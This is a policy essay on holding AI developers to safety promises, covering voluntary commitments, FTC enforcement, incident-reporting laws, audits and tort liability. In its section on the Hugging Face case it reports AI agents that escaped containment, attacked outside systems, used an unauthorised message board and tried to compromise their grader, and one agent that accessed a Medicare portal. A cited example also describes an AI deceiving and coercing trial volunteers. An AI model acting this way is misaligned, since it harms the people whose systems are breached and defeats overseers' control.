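A company's framework can also be weak. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded 12 frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. The grades measure what the companies wrote, not whether they followed it, and the criteria go beyond what the signatories had promised, so a low score doesn't show that a company broke its commitment.

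The lack of a deadline can protect a company even when the facts are public. In August 2025, Time magazine reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google had made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available in March but did not publish a safety report until weeks later. The signatories had promised transparency without setting a deadline, and Google maintained that it was keeping its commitments.

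By contrast, naming a verifier makes a failure easy to spot. At the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, four developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access by late April 2024. The institute knew which developers had given it access but could not make the others provide it. When the magazine asked the responsible ministry whether voluntary promises were enough, the ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

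### Pledges in a laboratory

Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, countries set their own targets and then review one another's progress, an arrangement known as "pledge and review". The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested it in *An experimental investigation into 'pledge and review' in climate negotiations* (2016). Participants played a threshold game, in which everyone in a group risks losing money unless their total contributions are large enough. They proposed a target for the group, pledged individual amounts, and then decided how much to give. Some groups also had a review stage.

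The groups with a review set higher targets and pledged more, but the review had little effect on how much they gave.

A simple version of the game shows why pledges can fail. Suppose five players will each lose $10 unless the group gives $20, and each pledges $4. A player who trusts the other four to give will give her $4 too, because it saves her $10. If she expects them to fall short, she will keep her money, because her $4 would not prevent the loss. This is much like the stag hunt in the second table.

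Now suppose the players know only that the threshold is somewhere between $10 and $30, with every amount equally likely. Within that range, each extra dollar raises the chance of success by 5 percentage points, which is worth 50 cents to the player who gives it. She does better to keep the dollar, even though giving it would be worth $2.50 to the group. The uncertainty turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Barrett and Dannenberg found a similar effect in a 2012 experiment, in which most groups reached a threshold they knew exactly, but groups that knew only its range fell far short.

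Developers' situation resembles the harder version of the game, because nobody knows how much restraint would be enough to prevent a disaster. They also can't see each other's contributions as clearly as the players could. Eleven companies published nothing adequate about protecting their model weights, so rivals would have had little to review. Generous players in the experiment could make up for stingy ones, but developers can't make up for a careless rival if that rival alone is enough to cause a disaster.

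Still, the players risked small sums and did not have to face customers, staff or regulators afterwards. Developers do, and they may lose recruits or a government contract if they break a pledge. The experiment is good evidence that review alone does little, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if the reviewer could impose a penalty.

### From a promise to a court

In the United States, a company that breaks a voluntary commitment may have violated Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which doesn't mention AI but bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. Alvaro Bedoya, then an FTC commissioner, said in 2023 that a company making a deceptive claim about AI "can be held accountable", according to IAPP's *After White House announcement top tech companies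 form AI partnership* (2023).

Claims about the present are the easiest to enforce. If a developer says "we test every model before release" but has released one untested, the statement is false. If it says "we will test every model" and later changes its mind, the FTC would usually need to show that the developer never meant to keep the promise, or that it let customers go on believing the promise after abandoning it. If it says "we aim to be responsible", the statement may be too vague to prove false.

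The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement under section 5, but it can obtain an order and fine the company for violating it. Facebook settled charges in 2012 that it had broken its privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order. An AI developer might therefore face little penalty for a first broken promise but a very large fine for a second. Private citizens can't sue under section 5, so a hospital that suffers an attack would depend on the agency to act.

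Investors can sue over false statements that mattered to the price of their shares, but ordinarily they must show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth. If the falsehood is in the documents a company files when it first sells shares to the public, buyers can recover from the company without proving that anyone intended it, as long as the falsehood was material. Anthropic's October 2026 filing for prospective investors is such a document, so any safety statements in it carry more legal weight than the same words in a blog post. OpenAI will be in the same position if it files one.

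Vague promises are hard to enforce through investor lawsuits. In 2017, a federal appeals court rejected a claim that Hewlett-Packard had misled investors by promoting its ethics code while its chief executive was breaking it, because the court considered the code aspirational. For safety purposes, these lawsuits also compensate the wrong people. If a developer's AI agents attack a hospital and the developer's shares fall by 10%, shareholders may recover their losses, but the hospital gets nothing from their lawsuit.

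A public pledge is rarely a contract, because nobody gave the developer anything in return for it and the developer probably didn't intend to be legally bound. Someone who reasonably relied on the pledge and lost money might have a claim, but a hospital that never read it would struggle to show reliance.

A developer can turn a pledge into a contract by writing it into an agreement with a customer. Suppose a hospital group buys access to A's model on condition that an auditor the group chooses runs a security test before each update, and that A refunds a year's fees if it skips one. This contract has all four elements of a checkable promise. A government could use the same clause in its own purchases without waiting for a law. OpenAI said in October that it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors, but these protect less because the developer is the assessor's customer and can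 agree with the assessor to change the terms.

### The FTC inquiry

The FTC confirmed on September 30, 2026, a day after the accord, that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers. According to AI Central, the inquiry had begun weeks earlier and concerned how the companies contained their agents and what they disclosed about incidents. The agency reportedly planned to demand documents and testimony from executives at OpenAI and Anthropic, and from METR, a nonprofit that had examined several of the incidents.

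These steps are ways of gathering evidence. In mid-October the agency had not yet decided whether anyone had broken the law, and AP could not get a comment from it.

Even at this stage, the investigation makes the companies more answerable than the accord does. A company can refuse to answer a journalist, but a court can enforce a legal demand for documents. Those documents could show whether executives knew that a public statement was false, which no outside scorecard can do. If the agency asks only about harm to consumers, though, it may never check whether companies kept other promises, such as a commitment to share information with rivals.

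The agency's independence is another concern. Andrew Ferguson, its chairman, attended the lunch where Trump and the executives celebrated the accord. Days later, Trump named him as one of four leaders of a Super Intelligence Force meant to keep America ahead in AI. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the group will consult AI companies, among others, and report on the technology's risks and opportunities within 120 days, around the start of February 2027. Ferguson has been openly suspicious of the leading developers, so there is little reason to think he will be lenient with them, but he may now have to penalise companies whose success his other job depends on.

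### Whether punishment teaches companies to promise less

Critics of punishing broken promises usually argue that companies will respond by making fewer or vaguer ones. A developer that promises nothing can't break its word, so strict enforcement may mostly penalize the developers that tried to set a standard.

Mondaq's *2026 Annual Report And Proxy Season*, a legal guide to company reporting, suggests that it may be prudent to limit liability by describing climate initiatives "in aspirational terms rather than as commitments". It makes an exception for companies that are working towards a goal by a set date and are ready for follow-up questions. AI companies have the same incentive, and their promises have become vaguer in some respects. The 2023 commitments included guidelines for tests and public reports that the 2026 accord lacks, as Sarah Myers West told AP. However, nobody had punished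 the signatories for breaking the earlier commitments, so fear of punishment is probably not the main reason for the vaguer promises.

Enforcing promises may also benefit the public even if companies then make fewer of them. Suppose companies make ten promises of equal value and keep five. If enforcement raises the share they keep to 90%, the public is better off as long as companies still make at least six. The public also gains from knowing which promises to rely on. A hospital that believes a developer's false claim about testing may skip its own precautions, leaving it less safe than if the developer had said nothing.

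Regulators can reduce the problem by punishing deception rather than every change of plan. Customers and rivals can adjust if a developer gives six months' notice before dropping a commitment and explains why, but not if it drops the commitment secretly. Regulators should be equally lenient with companies that report their own failures. If Anthropic had expected a fine for disclosing the false police tip, it would have had a reason to hide the tip.

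A developer that makes no commitments may still face consequences. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair practices as well as deceptive ones, and the FTC can call a practice unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. A careless developer could meet that description. Large customers can also refuse to buy from a developer that won't make the promises its rivals make. These pressures are weaker against a developer whose model everyone wants. Only a law that sets a minimum standard would reliably bind such a company, whether or not it had promised anything.

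## Reporting duties and outside inspection

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that apply to the largest developers, whether or not they have made voluntary commitments. These laws require developers to report serious incidents to a government and to follow their own published safety frameworks, but for the most part they don't set a level of safety that a model must meet. Illinois will also require a yearly outside audit from 2028.

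### How a report changes who is to blame

Suppose developer A discovers that AI agents can escape from a test environment that several companies use. A month later, developer B's agents escape from the same environment and damage a hospital's computers. If A told nobody, it is partly to blame, because it knew about the danger and could have warned the others. B and the government can say that they didn't know, but B's excuse fails if ordinary care would have revealed the flaw.

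If A instead reported the flaw to the government on March 3, the government had four weeks to warn B. It can no longer claim it didn't know, and if the report was confidential, only the government and A could have warned B. A has handed the government much of the responsibility for alerting the industry, but A still has to fix its own tests.

Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame depends on what a party thought possible, so it can be used to measure how much a report changes officials' blame for staying silent. Suppose a government warning would have prevented the damage, and officials thought before the report that there was a 2% chance of such a flaw. Their degree of blame for staying silent is then 0.02. If the report raises their estimate to 90%, their degree of blame rises to 0.9. A's blame for its own careless testing doesn't fall as the officials' blame rises.

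A dated report also helps settle arguments about who knew what. Evidence of how an incident began is often scattered and soon overwritten, so the European Commission wants developers to keep records before anything goes wrong, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Commission also says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which gives a company's lawyers less reason to advise against reporting.

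A company's leaders may also be unaware of dangers that their staff have noticed. California requires large developers to let safety staff report dangers anonymously, and to share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. A director who has received such a report can't easily blame an engineer for keeping quiet.

### What the laws require

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) take most of their definitions from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. The EU AI Act's *Article 55* states the duty in general terms, and the EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) adds detail for developers that choose to sign it.

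| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit duties from 2028 | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 |
| Who must report | Anyone training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Same | Same | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" |
| What they report | Critical safety incidents | Same | Same | Serious incidents |
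| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| How fast | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
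| Must a developer follow its own framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 | Yes, if it signed the code |

The state laws define a critical safety incident narrowly. It can be a death or injury that results from stolen model weights or loss of control of a model. It can also be harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that one incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Or it can be a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A model that wiped a hospital's records without hurting anyone would usually not count.

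The European code is broader. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), signatories have two days to report a model they reasonably suspect of seriously disrupting critical infrastructure. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had proposed giving companies 15 days to report incidents, as California does, and requiring reports only of incidents that had definitely happened. The legislature wanted a 72-hour deadline and a duty to report threats that companies believed to be imminent, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The final law has the 72-hour deadline but not the separate duty to report imminent threats. A government that chooses not to require reports of near misses is partly responsible for failing to learn from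 them.

The contents of a report matter as much as its speed. In the three states, a developer must give little more than the date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the European code also asks for the chain of events, the model's part in them and the root cause. It asks for updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. An investigator could use the European report to work out who contributed to the harm, while a Californian report might establish only that the developer knew about it. New York's law preserves a developer's right to argue that someone or something else was responsible.

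The state fines are small for a developer that earns $10 billion a year, which takes in $1 million roughly every 53 minutes. If it expects to lose $50 million in sales by reporting an incident, hiding the incident and paying a $1 million fine is cheaper even when discovery is certain, ignoring the other costs of getting caught. The European maximum for the same company would be $300 million, so hiding would pay only if the chance of discovery were below one in six. The state laws fine only developers with revenue above $500 million, so a smaller company that trains a powerful model must report incidents but faces no fine under these laws if it doesn't.

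A state that receives a report must review it, but the laws don't require any further action or give the state power to stop a model. California may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and state agencies. If federal officials receive a report, they also share responsibility, because they then know about the danger and have more power to act. When he signed the Illinois law, Governor JB Pritzker said Congress and the president had failed to pass similar legislation because many of them were "captive to special interests", according to the Springfield Business Journal.

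Federal law could still displace these rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, but Congress had passed no such law by early December. All three states would accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule, though Illinois would do so only if that rule also required independent audits. New York last amended its law in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Neither New York nor Illinois can enforce its new duties until January, so there is very little enforcement to judge the laws by.

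### When a safety framework becomes binding

SB 53 legally requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, while most voluntary commitments can be broken without legal consequence. But each developer still writes its own framework and can change it.

California's law does little to stop a developer from openly abandoning a commitment, though it makes doing so secretly hard. Suppose a developer's framework promises three months of testing before each release. If the developer releases a model after one month, the state's attorney general can seek a fine. If it first shortens the promised testing period to one month, it only has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. On this reading, Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause was probably lawful, since the company published its reasons.

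A developer could still use these laws to make its restraint credible. It could write a limit on the speed of development into its framework and keep it there. The state would then enforce the limit, so the developer would not need a private pact with its rivals. A rival could watch for changes to the framework, though it would also need some way to know whether the developer was obeying the limit.

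### What OpenAI knew, and when

OpenAI later said that its agents attacked Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20. So OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agents had done until about a week after the attack.

No state deadline covers that week, because each deadline starts running only when the developer learns of an incident. This could give developers a reason not to look for incidents. The European code goes further by requiring signatories to watch outside sources, such as news reports, for signs of incidents. OpenAI has signed the code, so Hugging Face's announcement should have prompted it to check its own systems from July 16. A duty to monitor agents closely during tests would probably have helped sooner.

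Only California's law was in force among the three state laws, and the case that it required OpenAI to report the attack is reasonable but not certain. Nobody is known to have been hurt, so the attack was reportable only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls. According to Holland & Knight, the agents used an unauthorised message board and tried to compromise the system that was grading them. OpenAI could reply that the law exempts tests "designed to elicit this behavior", but the exemption fits poorly because the test was meant to draw out hacking skills and presumably not deception of OpenAI. The attorney general would also have to show that the deception revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

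It is also doubtful that European law imposed a duty to report, because the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they reach the market, and about 95% of the agents ran an internal research model. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) indicates that internal use doesn't exempt a model with systemic risk once it is in service, but a model in a benchmark test is arguably not yet in service. The other 5%, or about 60 agents, are a better basis for a duty to report because they ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. Even so, the Commission could not enforce these rules until August 2, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

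OpenAI spoke publicly about its role before the end of July, so California's deadline would not have made it speak sooner. SB 53's rule on frameworks might have mattered more, because if OpenAI's framework described containment that the test lacked, California could have sued over the difference even though nobody was hurt.

OpenAI took longer to tell the victim about an incident in Australia. In June, one of its agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told Australia on September 10. Its responsibility for the time before August depends on whether ordinary monitoring would have revealed the access. It was clearly responsible for the delay after it knew, because Australian officials could not respond to an incident they had not heard about. From September 10, they shared responsibility for protecting patients.

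The table shows when reports would have been due if both incidents had been reportable and all the rules had been in force. OpenAI is assumed to have learned of the Medicare access sometime in August.

| Time limit | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours (New York, Illinois) | July 23 | August 4 to September 3 |
| 5 days (European code, serious cybersecurity breach) | July 25 | August 6 to September 5 |
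| 15 days (California) | August 4 | August 16 to September 15 |

Under a 72-hour rule, the Medicare report would have come at least a week earlier. But the three state laws would probably not have applied, because access to a portal is not a critical safety incident unless it also involves injury, catastrophic harm or deception of the developer. The access might have counted as a serious breach under the European code, though it is uncertain how far that code applies when the victims are in Australia.

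Even if these rules had applied, OpenAI would ordinarily have reported to officials in California, New York, Illinois or the European Union, not in Australia. New York's office may forward reports to "other governmental entities", which might include a foreign government, but California's list of recipients doesn't mention one. A better rule would require a developer to notify the owner of any system its agents entered without permission, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened, even if the damage was small.

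### Inspectors who work inside the company

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside inspector who works inside a developer. In Amodei's proposal, organisations such as METR would have continuing access to a company's systems and training, similar to an employee's. They would report incidents as they happen, independently assess how models behave, and check that staff follow safety procedures. An evaluator at OpenAI with access to the agents' activity might have noticed the attack on Hugging Face before July 20, and could at least have recorded when the staff noticed it.

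Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compared to the federal supervisors who work inside large banks. The comparison supports close access, but bank supervisors also have government authority, and a bank can't choose or dismiss them. A developer that invites evaluators can choose friendly ones and may be able to end their access if they find something embarrassing.

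Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official who oversaw its recommendation on the ethics of AI, asks how the evaluators would be selected. She says companies shouldn't be the only judges of risks from products they profit from, and suspects that Amodei's plan could help the industry avoid regulation. She also argues that governments that fail to act commit "a higher offense" than companies that negligently lose control of their agents. That seems too harsh on a government that knew nothing, but more reasonable for one that ignored several reports.

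Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that Illinois's yearly audit requirement has no counterpart in California or New York. The developer will choose and pay the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. An auditor that wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. The auditor will also mainly check whether the developer followed its own framework and the law's other requirements, so a developer could pass by following a weak framework.

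Suppose A is 60% sure that B is holding back, but under the second table above it needs to be more than 75% sure to hold back too. B has published a speed limit, and an auditor checks whether B kept to it. If the auditor passes 95% of developers that keep such limits and 20% of those that break them, a clean audit raises A's confidence to 0.57/(0.57 + 0.08), or about 88%, and A holds back. If a more lenient auditor passes 80% of those that break them, a clean audit raises A's confidence only to about 64%, so A races even if B is telling the truth.

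Developers can pay for inspection without choosing the inspector. New York will charge large developers a share of the cost of running its new office, and it could fund evaluators the same way and have the office appoint them. The office would need staff who understand the findings. Ramos makes a similar point about the federal government's voluntary pre-release reviews, which she thinks would need a great deal of public expertise to complete within 30 days.

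### Talks that never began

All these duties concern what happens at a single developer. They might reveal that developer A skipped a test or that developer B's agents escaped, but not that A ignored B's proposal for a common limit, or that a government declined to host a meeting about one. New York will require each large developer to name three people officials can contact, but it won't require officials to contact them about an agreement.

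A law could also create a record of these omissions. A developer could file its proposed terms for a shared limit with a public agency, which would send them to the other developers. After 60 days, the agency would publish their answers and name any developer that hadn't replied. The agency would also have to say whether it was willing to convene talks. Any limit the developers agreed on might still need an antitrust exemption.

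## Tort liability for harm that several developers helped to cause

Reports and audits can show which developer did what, but to be compensated for its losses, a hospital usually has to sue under tort law, which lets people recover money for most wrongs other than broken contracts. The threat of such suits could also slow a race between developers without any agreement among them, because large enough damages would deter racing just as a fine would.

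### What a victim has to prove

Suppose developers A and B discuss a shared security test, fail to agree on it, and both release models without it. Criminals then use A's model to shut down a hospital's computers. Most claims of this kind are for negligence, and the hospital would have to prove four things:

1. A had a duty to take reasonable care to avoid this kind of harm.
2. A breached that duty by doing less than a reasonable developer would have done.
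3. The breach caused the harm, which courts usually check with the but-for test.
4. The hospital suffered a loss that the law compensates.

A company has no general duty to reach a safety agreement with its competitors, so the failed talks are not a breach. A's breach was releasing the model untested, and that would be a breach even if A and B had never talked. The talks may still be useful evidence. If A's engineers told B that the test took two weeks and would catch this sort of misuse, A would struggle to persuade a jury that the danger was unforeseeable or the test impractical.

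Under Judge Learned Hand's formula for breach in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a reasonable person takes a precaution if it costs less than the chance of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. If the test costs A $2 million and removes a 1% chance of a $500 million loss, it saves $5 million on average, so skipping it is careless. A might reply that a two-week delay would also have shifted $20 million of its sales to B. A court that counted those sales would excuse carelessness because of the competition that caused it. It seems better to leave most of the lost sales out of the calculation, since B gains much of what A loses.

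Negligence suits can address careless acts that developers commit during a race, but mostly not the decision to race. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, the law professor Gabriel Weil points out that when a driver hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. Similarly, a court would probably hear a claim that a developer skipped a two-week test, but not a claim that it should have waited a year before building such a powerful model.

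### Why "everyone does it" is no defence

In March 1928, two coal barges sank in a gale off New Jersey while tugs were towing them from Virginia to New York. Radio forecasts had warned of the gale, but neither tug had a working receiver. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new and available devices.

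If all five leading developers skip an obvious test, each may be liable to the people its own model injures, and none can defend itself by showing that the others skipped it too. OpenAI's policy is to sometimes adjust its safeguards when a rival is careless. The rival's carelessness might explain a lower standard, but a court would not find that standard reasonable for that reason alone.

Industry custom has more force against a company that falls below it. Courts generally treat a failure to follow safety-oriented industry standards as evidence of negligence, according to Lawfare. A voluntary standard can therefore have some legal effect on a company that never accepted it. If four developers adopt a safety test and a fifth refuses, people the fifth later harms will have a good argument that it was negligent.

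The tug owner could have bought a radio, but nobody has yet invented precautions against some AI dangers. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that following best practice may not make a model safe, because controlling AI systems is an unsolved technical problem. A victim would then struggle to name a precaution the developer should have taken.

Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* defends negligence as the main basis for AI liability but proposes changing it to deal with this. If a model does something closely analogous to a crime, he would let the victim put the case to a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. The agents that broke into Hugging Face would be a good example. He would also let victims recover for some purely economic losses, for which courts are often reluctant to allow negligence claims.

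### Which developers pay

Suppose criminals use A's model to find a weakness in the hospital's software and B's to write the attack. The hospital loses $10 million, and a jury assigns 70% of the fault to A and 30% to B. Under *joint and several liability*, the hospital can collect the full $10 million from A, which can then claim $3 million from B. If B is bankrupt, A bears that loss. Under *several liability*, each developer pays only its own share, so if B is bankrupt, the hospital recovers only $7 million.

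American states use different rules. California applies joint and several liability to economic losses such as medical bills, and several liability to pain and suffering. Some states also let the jury assign a share of fault to the criminals. Under several liability, the victim then loses that share too, because the criminals have usually disappeared.

Both rules cover only those who contributed to the injury. They don't cover developer C if nobody used its model in the attack, even if C was just as careless. They probably don't cover B either if it only hurried A. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, considers a developer that publishes details of its model, which helps others catch up and so leads the front-runners to take less care. He thinks holding that developer liable for the resulting harm would be neither appropriate nor feasible.

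The closest precedent for holding a developer liable for harm caused by a competitor it was racing is *Bierczynski v. Rogers* (1968). Two drivers were racing on a public road in Delaware when one of them hit an oncoming car. The other driver stopped before reaching it, but the court held him liable too because he had taken part in the race. A victim could argue that AI developers are in the same position. However, racing on a public road is careless in itself, while the law encourages companies to compete. The victim would need evidence that the developers knew they were pushing one another to skip precautions and carried on. Their leaders' public statements about competitive pressure are some evidence of that, but probably not enough.

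Sometimes the victim can't tell which wrongdoer caused the injury. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Nobody could say whose gun it came from. The California Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that he had not fired the pellet, and held both liable because neither could.

This rule could apply if escaped agents damaged the hospital and must have come from either A or B. The companies have the logs and the hospital doesn't, so it is fair to make them explain what happened, and the rule would give them a reason to keep good records. But it applies only if both companies were careless in a way that endangered the hospital. It also becomes harder to defend as the number of suspects grows, because with ten developers, each one probably didn't cause the damage.

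Hundreds of companies made chemically identical versions of DES, a drug doctors once prescribed to pregnant women, and daughters injured by the drug generally couldn't discover whose pills their mothers had taken (Page, *Write This Down*, 2019). In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let them sue companies that together held a substantial share of the market. Each company was liable in proportion to its own share unless it could show that it hadn't made the pills.

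Over many cases, this makes each company pay for about as much harm as it caused, but only if the products are equally dangerous, which AI models are not. Suppose A, B and C have equal shares of the market, and criminals make 100 attempts to misuse each model. If A and B each block 95 attempts and C blocks 50, then 60 attempts succeed, 50 of them with C's model. C caused 83% of the harm but would pay a third of the damages, while A and B would each pay four times what they should.

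| Rule | What it requires | Where it could apply to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | Several wrongdoers contributed to one injury | An attack that used two developers' models |
| *Summers v. Tice* | A few careless defendants, one of whom caused the injury | Escaped agents that came from A or B |
| Market-share liability | Interchangeable products from many sellers | One open model that many companies host in identical form |

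### Damages for disasters that nearly happened

These rules work only if someone can pay. A catastrophe could bankrupt every company involved, and the worst catastrophes might leave no courts. A developer therefore has little financial reason to care whether a disaster would cost $1 trillion or $10 trillion.

Weil proposes collecting the money earlier, after a *near miss*. This is an accident small enough for a court to compensate, in circumstances that could easily have led to a catastrophe. In his main example, an AI system running a drug trial can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. The developer could not have been sure that such a system would do nothing worse. Weil would make the developer compensate the patients and also pay *punitive damages*, which are damages beyond the victim's loss, for the larger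 risk it took.

Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion loss, which is an expected loss of $1 billion. If the same model has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a near miss, the punitive damages for a near miss must be $10 billion to make the developer's expected payment $1 billion as well. The developer then has as much reason to avoid the catastrophe as if it could pay for it.

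Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a general formula for what each victim receives in punitive damages:

*S* = *N* × (*C*<sub>P</sub>/*C*<sub>T</sub>) × (*E*<sub>P</sub>/*E*<sub>A</sub>)

*N* is the expected harm that no court could compensate, *C*<sub>P</sub> is the victim's actual loss, and *C*<sub>T</sub> is the total compensable harm expected from the model. If the near miss above would injure one victim and cost $50 million, *C*<sub>T</sub> is a tenth of that, or $5 million. *C*<sub>P</sub>/*C*<sub>T</sub> is then 10, and *S* is $10 billion, as before.

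The last fraction measures how closely the accident is related to the catastrophe. If precautions that halve the risk of an accident also halve the risk of catastrophe, *E*<sub>P</sub> is 1. If they reduce the risk of catastrophe by only 10%, it is 0.2. *E*<sub>A</sub> is the average over all the model's compensable accidents. Suppose the model could cause two kinds of accident, equally likely and equally costly, with values of 1 and 0.2. The first kind would carry about $8.3 billion in punitive damages and the second about $1.7 billion. A developer would gain little by preventing accidents unrelated to the catastrophe.

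Weil would combine these damages with *strict liability*, under which a company pays even if it was careful. American law already applies this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger. He would also require developers to carry insurance in proportion to what their models could do. Under his plan, each developer would pay for the danger it creates, which is much of what an agreement is meant to control, but would not be punished for failing to reach one.

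### How well the plan would work

Insolvency is still a problem, because many developers could not pay $10 billion either. Insurance would help, and Weil thought in 2024 that the largest policies covered about that much. But he accepts that the plan depends on near misses being much more common than catastrophes. The example above has 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe. If there were only ten, the damages for each would have to be $1 trillion, which nobody could collect. Some states would also have to change their insurance law. California, for example, doesn't let insurers pay punitive damages.

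Damages for a near miss would also be hard to set, because a jury would have to estimate the chance of something that didn't happen. Weil replies that regulators have to estimate the same risks and also decide what developers should do about them. That is a good answer to people who prefer detailed regulation, but it doesn't help a jury decide whether the chance was 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million, a difference that would change the punitive damages by a factor of 100.

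Weil is less worried about erratic juries. He thinks the incentive survives as long as their errors aren't biased in one direction, because developers respond to what they expect to pay. But that reasoning holds only for companies that can pay any award in full. Suppose juries award nothing half the time and $20 billion the other half, for an average of $10 billion. A developer that can pay at most $10 billion, including insurance, expects to pay only $5 billion.

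Existing law is a larger obstacle. Courts normally allow punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be constitutional. An extra $10 billion in punitive damages on a $50 million loss would be 200 times the compensation. Weil doubts that courts will make the changes he wants, but he thinks legislatures could, and that a law giving companies clear notice might satisfy the Supreme Court.

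Legislation would also reduce delay. A lawsuit can take years, during which a developer may release several new models. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, notes that a legislature, unlike a court, can credibly announce a rule before a case arises. Developers might then become more careful before anyone sues.

Ramakrishnan raises a different objection, which applies to all tort liability. Developers know the most about the dangers of their models, but fear of lawsuits discourages them from investigating those dangers or disclosing what they find. Weil's plan could make this worse, because $10 billion in punitive damages is far more than any state fine for hiding a near miss. One remedy would be to substantially reduce the punitive damages for a developer that promptly reported the accident. Ramakrishnan concludes that tort law needs support from rules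 that apply before harm occurs, with government bodies or neutral experts checking how developers investigate risks. Chen and colleagues reach a compatible result in an economic model of AI products, where liability greater than the actual harm can be useful but direct limits on extreme risk can work better.

### Making developers pay for one another's accidents

Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, operators of American nuclear reactors can be required to help pay for accidents at plants they don't own. Each operator buys $500 million of insurance for each site. If an accident costs more than that, every operator contributes up to about $158 million for each reactor it has, in instalments of at most about $25 million a year. With about 95 reactors, these contributions could total roughly $15 billion. No accident has yet cost enough to require them.

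Suppose an accident costs $5 billion. The operator's own insurance pays the first $500 million, and the remaining $4.5 billion comes to about $47 million per reactor. A company with ten reactors would owe about $474 million, even if it had never made a mistake.

Sharing costs this way weakens an operator's reason to be careful but gives the others a reason to watch it. The same would be true of developers. Suppose a test would cost A $10 million and reduce the expected cost of accidents by $30 million. If A bears all its own losses, it runs the test. If five developers share every loss equally, A saves only $6 million and skips it. The other four would together save $24 million if A ran the test, so they would gain by spending anything less than that to get A to run it.

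Something like this happened in the nuclear industry, as the political scientist Joseph Rees described in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the companies that ran nuclear plants feared that another serious accident anywhere could ruin them all, so they created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute sent teams that included staff from other companies to inspect each plant. It then presented the plants' ratings at a private meeting of chief executives, where those with poor results were embarrassed in front of their peers. In 1988, it sharply criticised the management of Philadelphia Electric, where operators at the Peach Bottom plant had slept on duty, and the company's top executives soon left.

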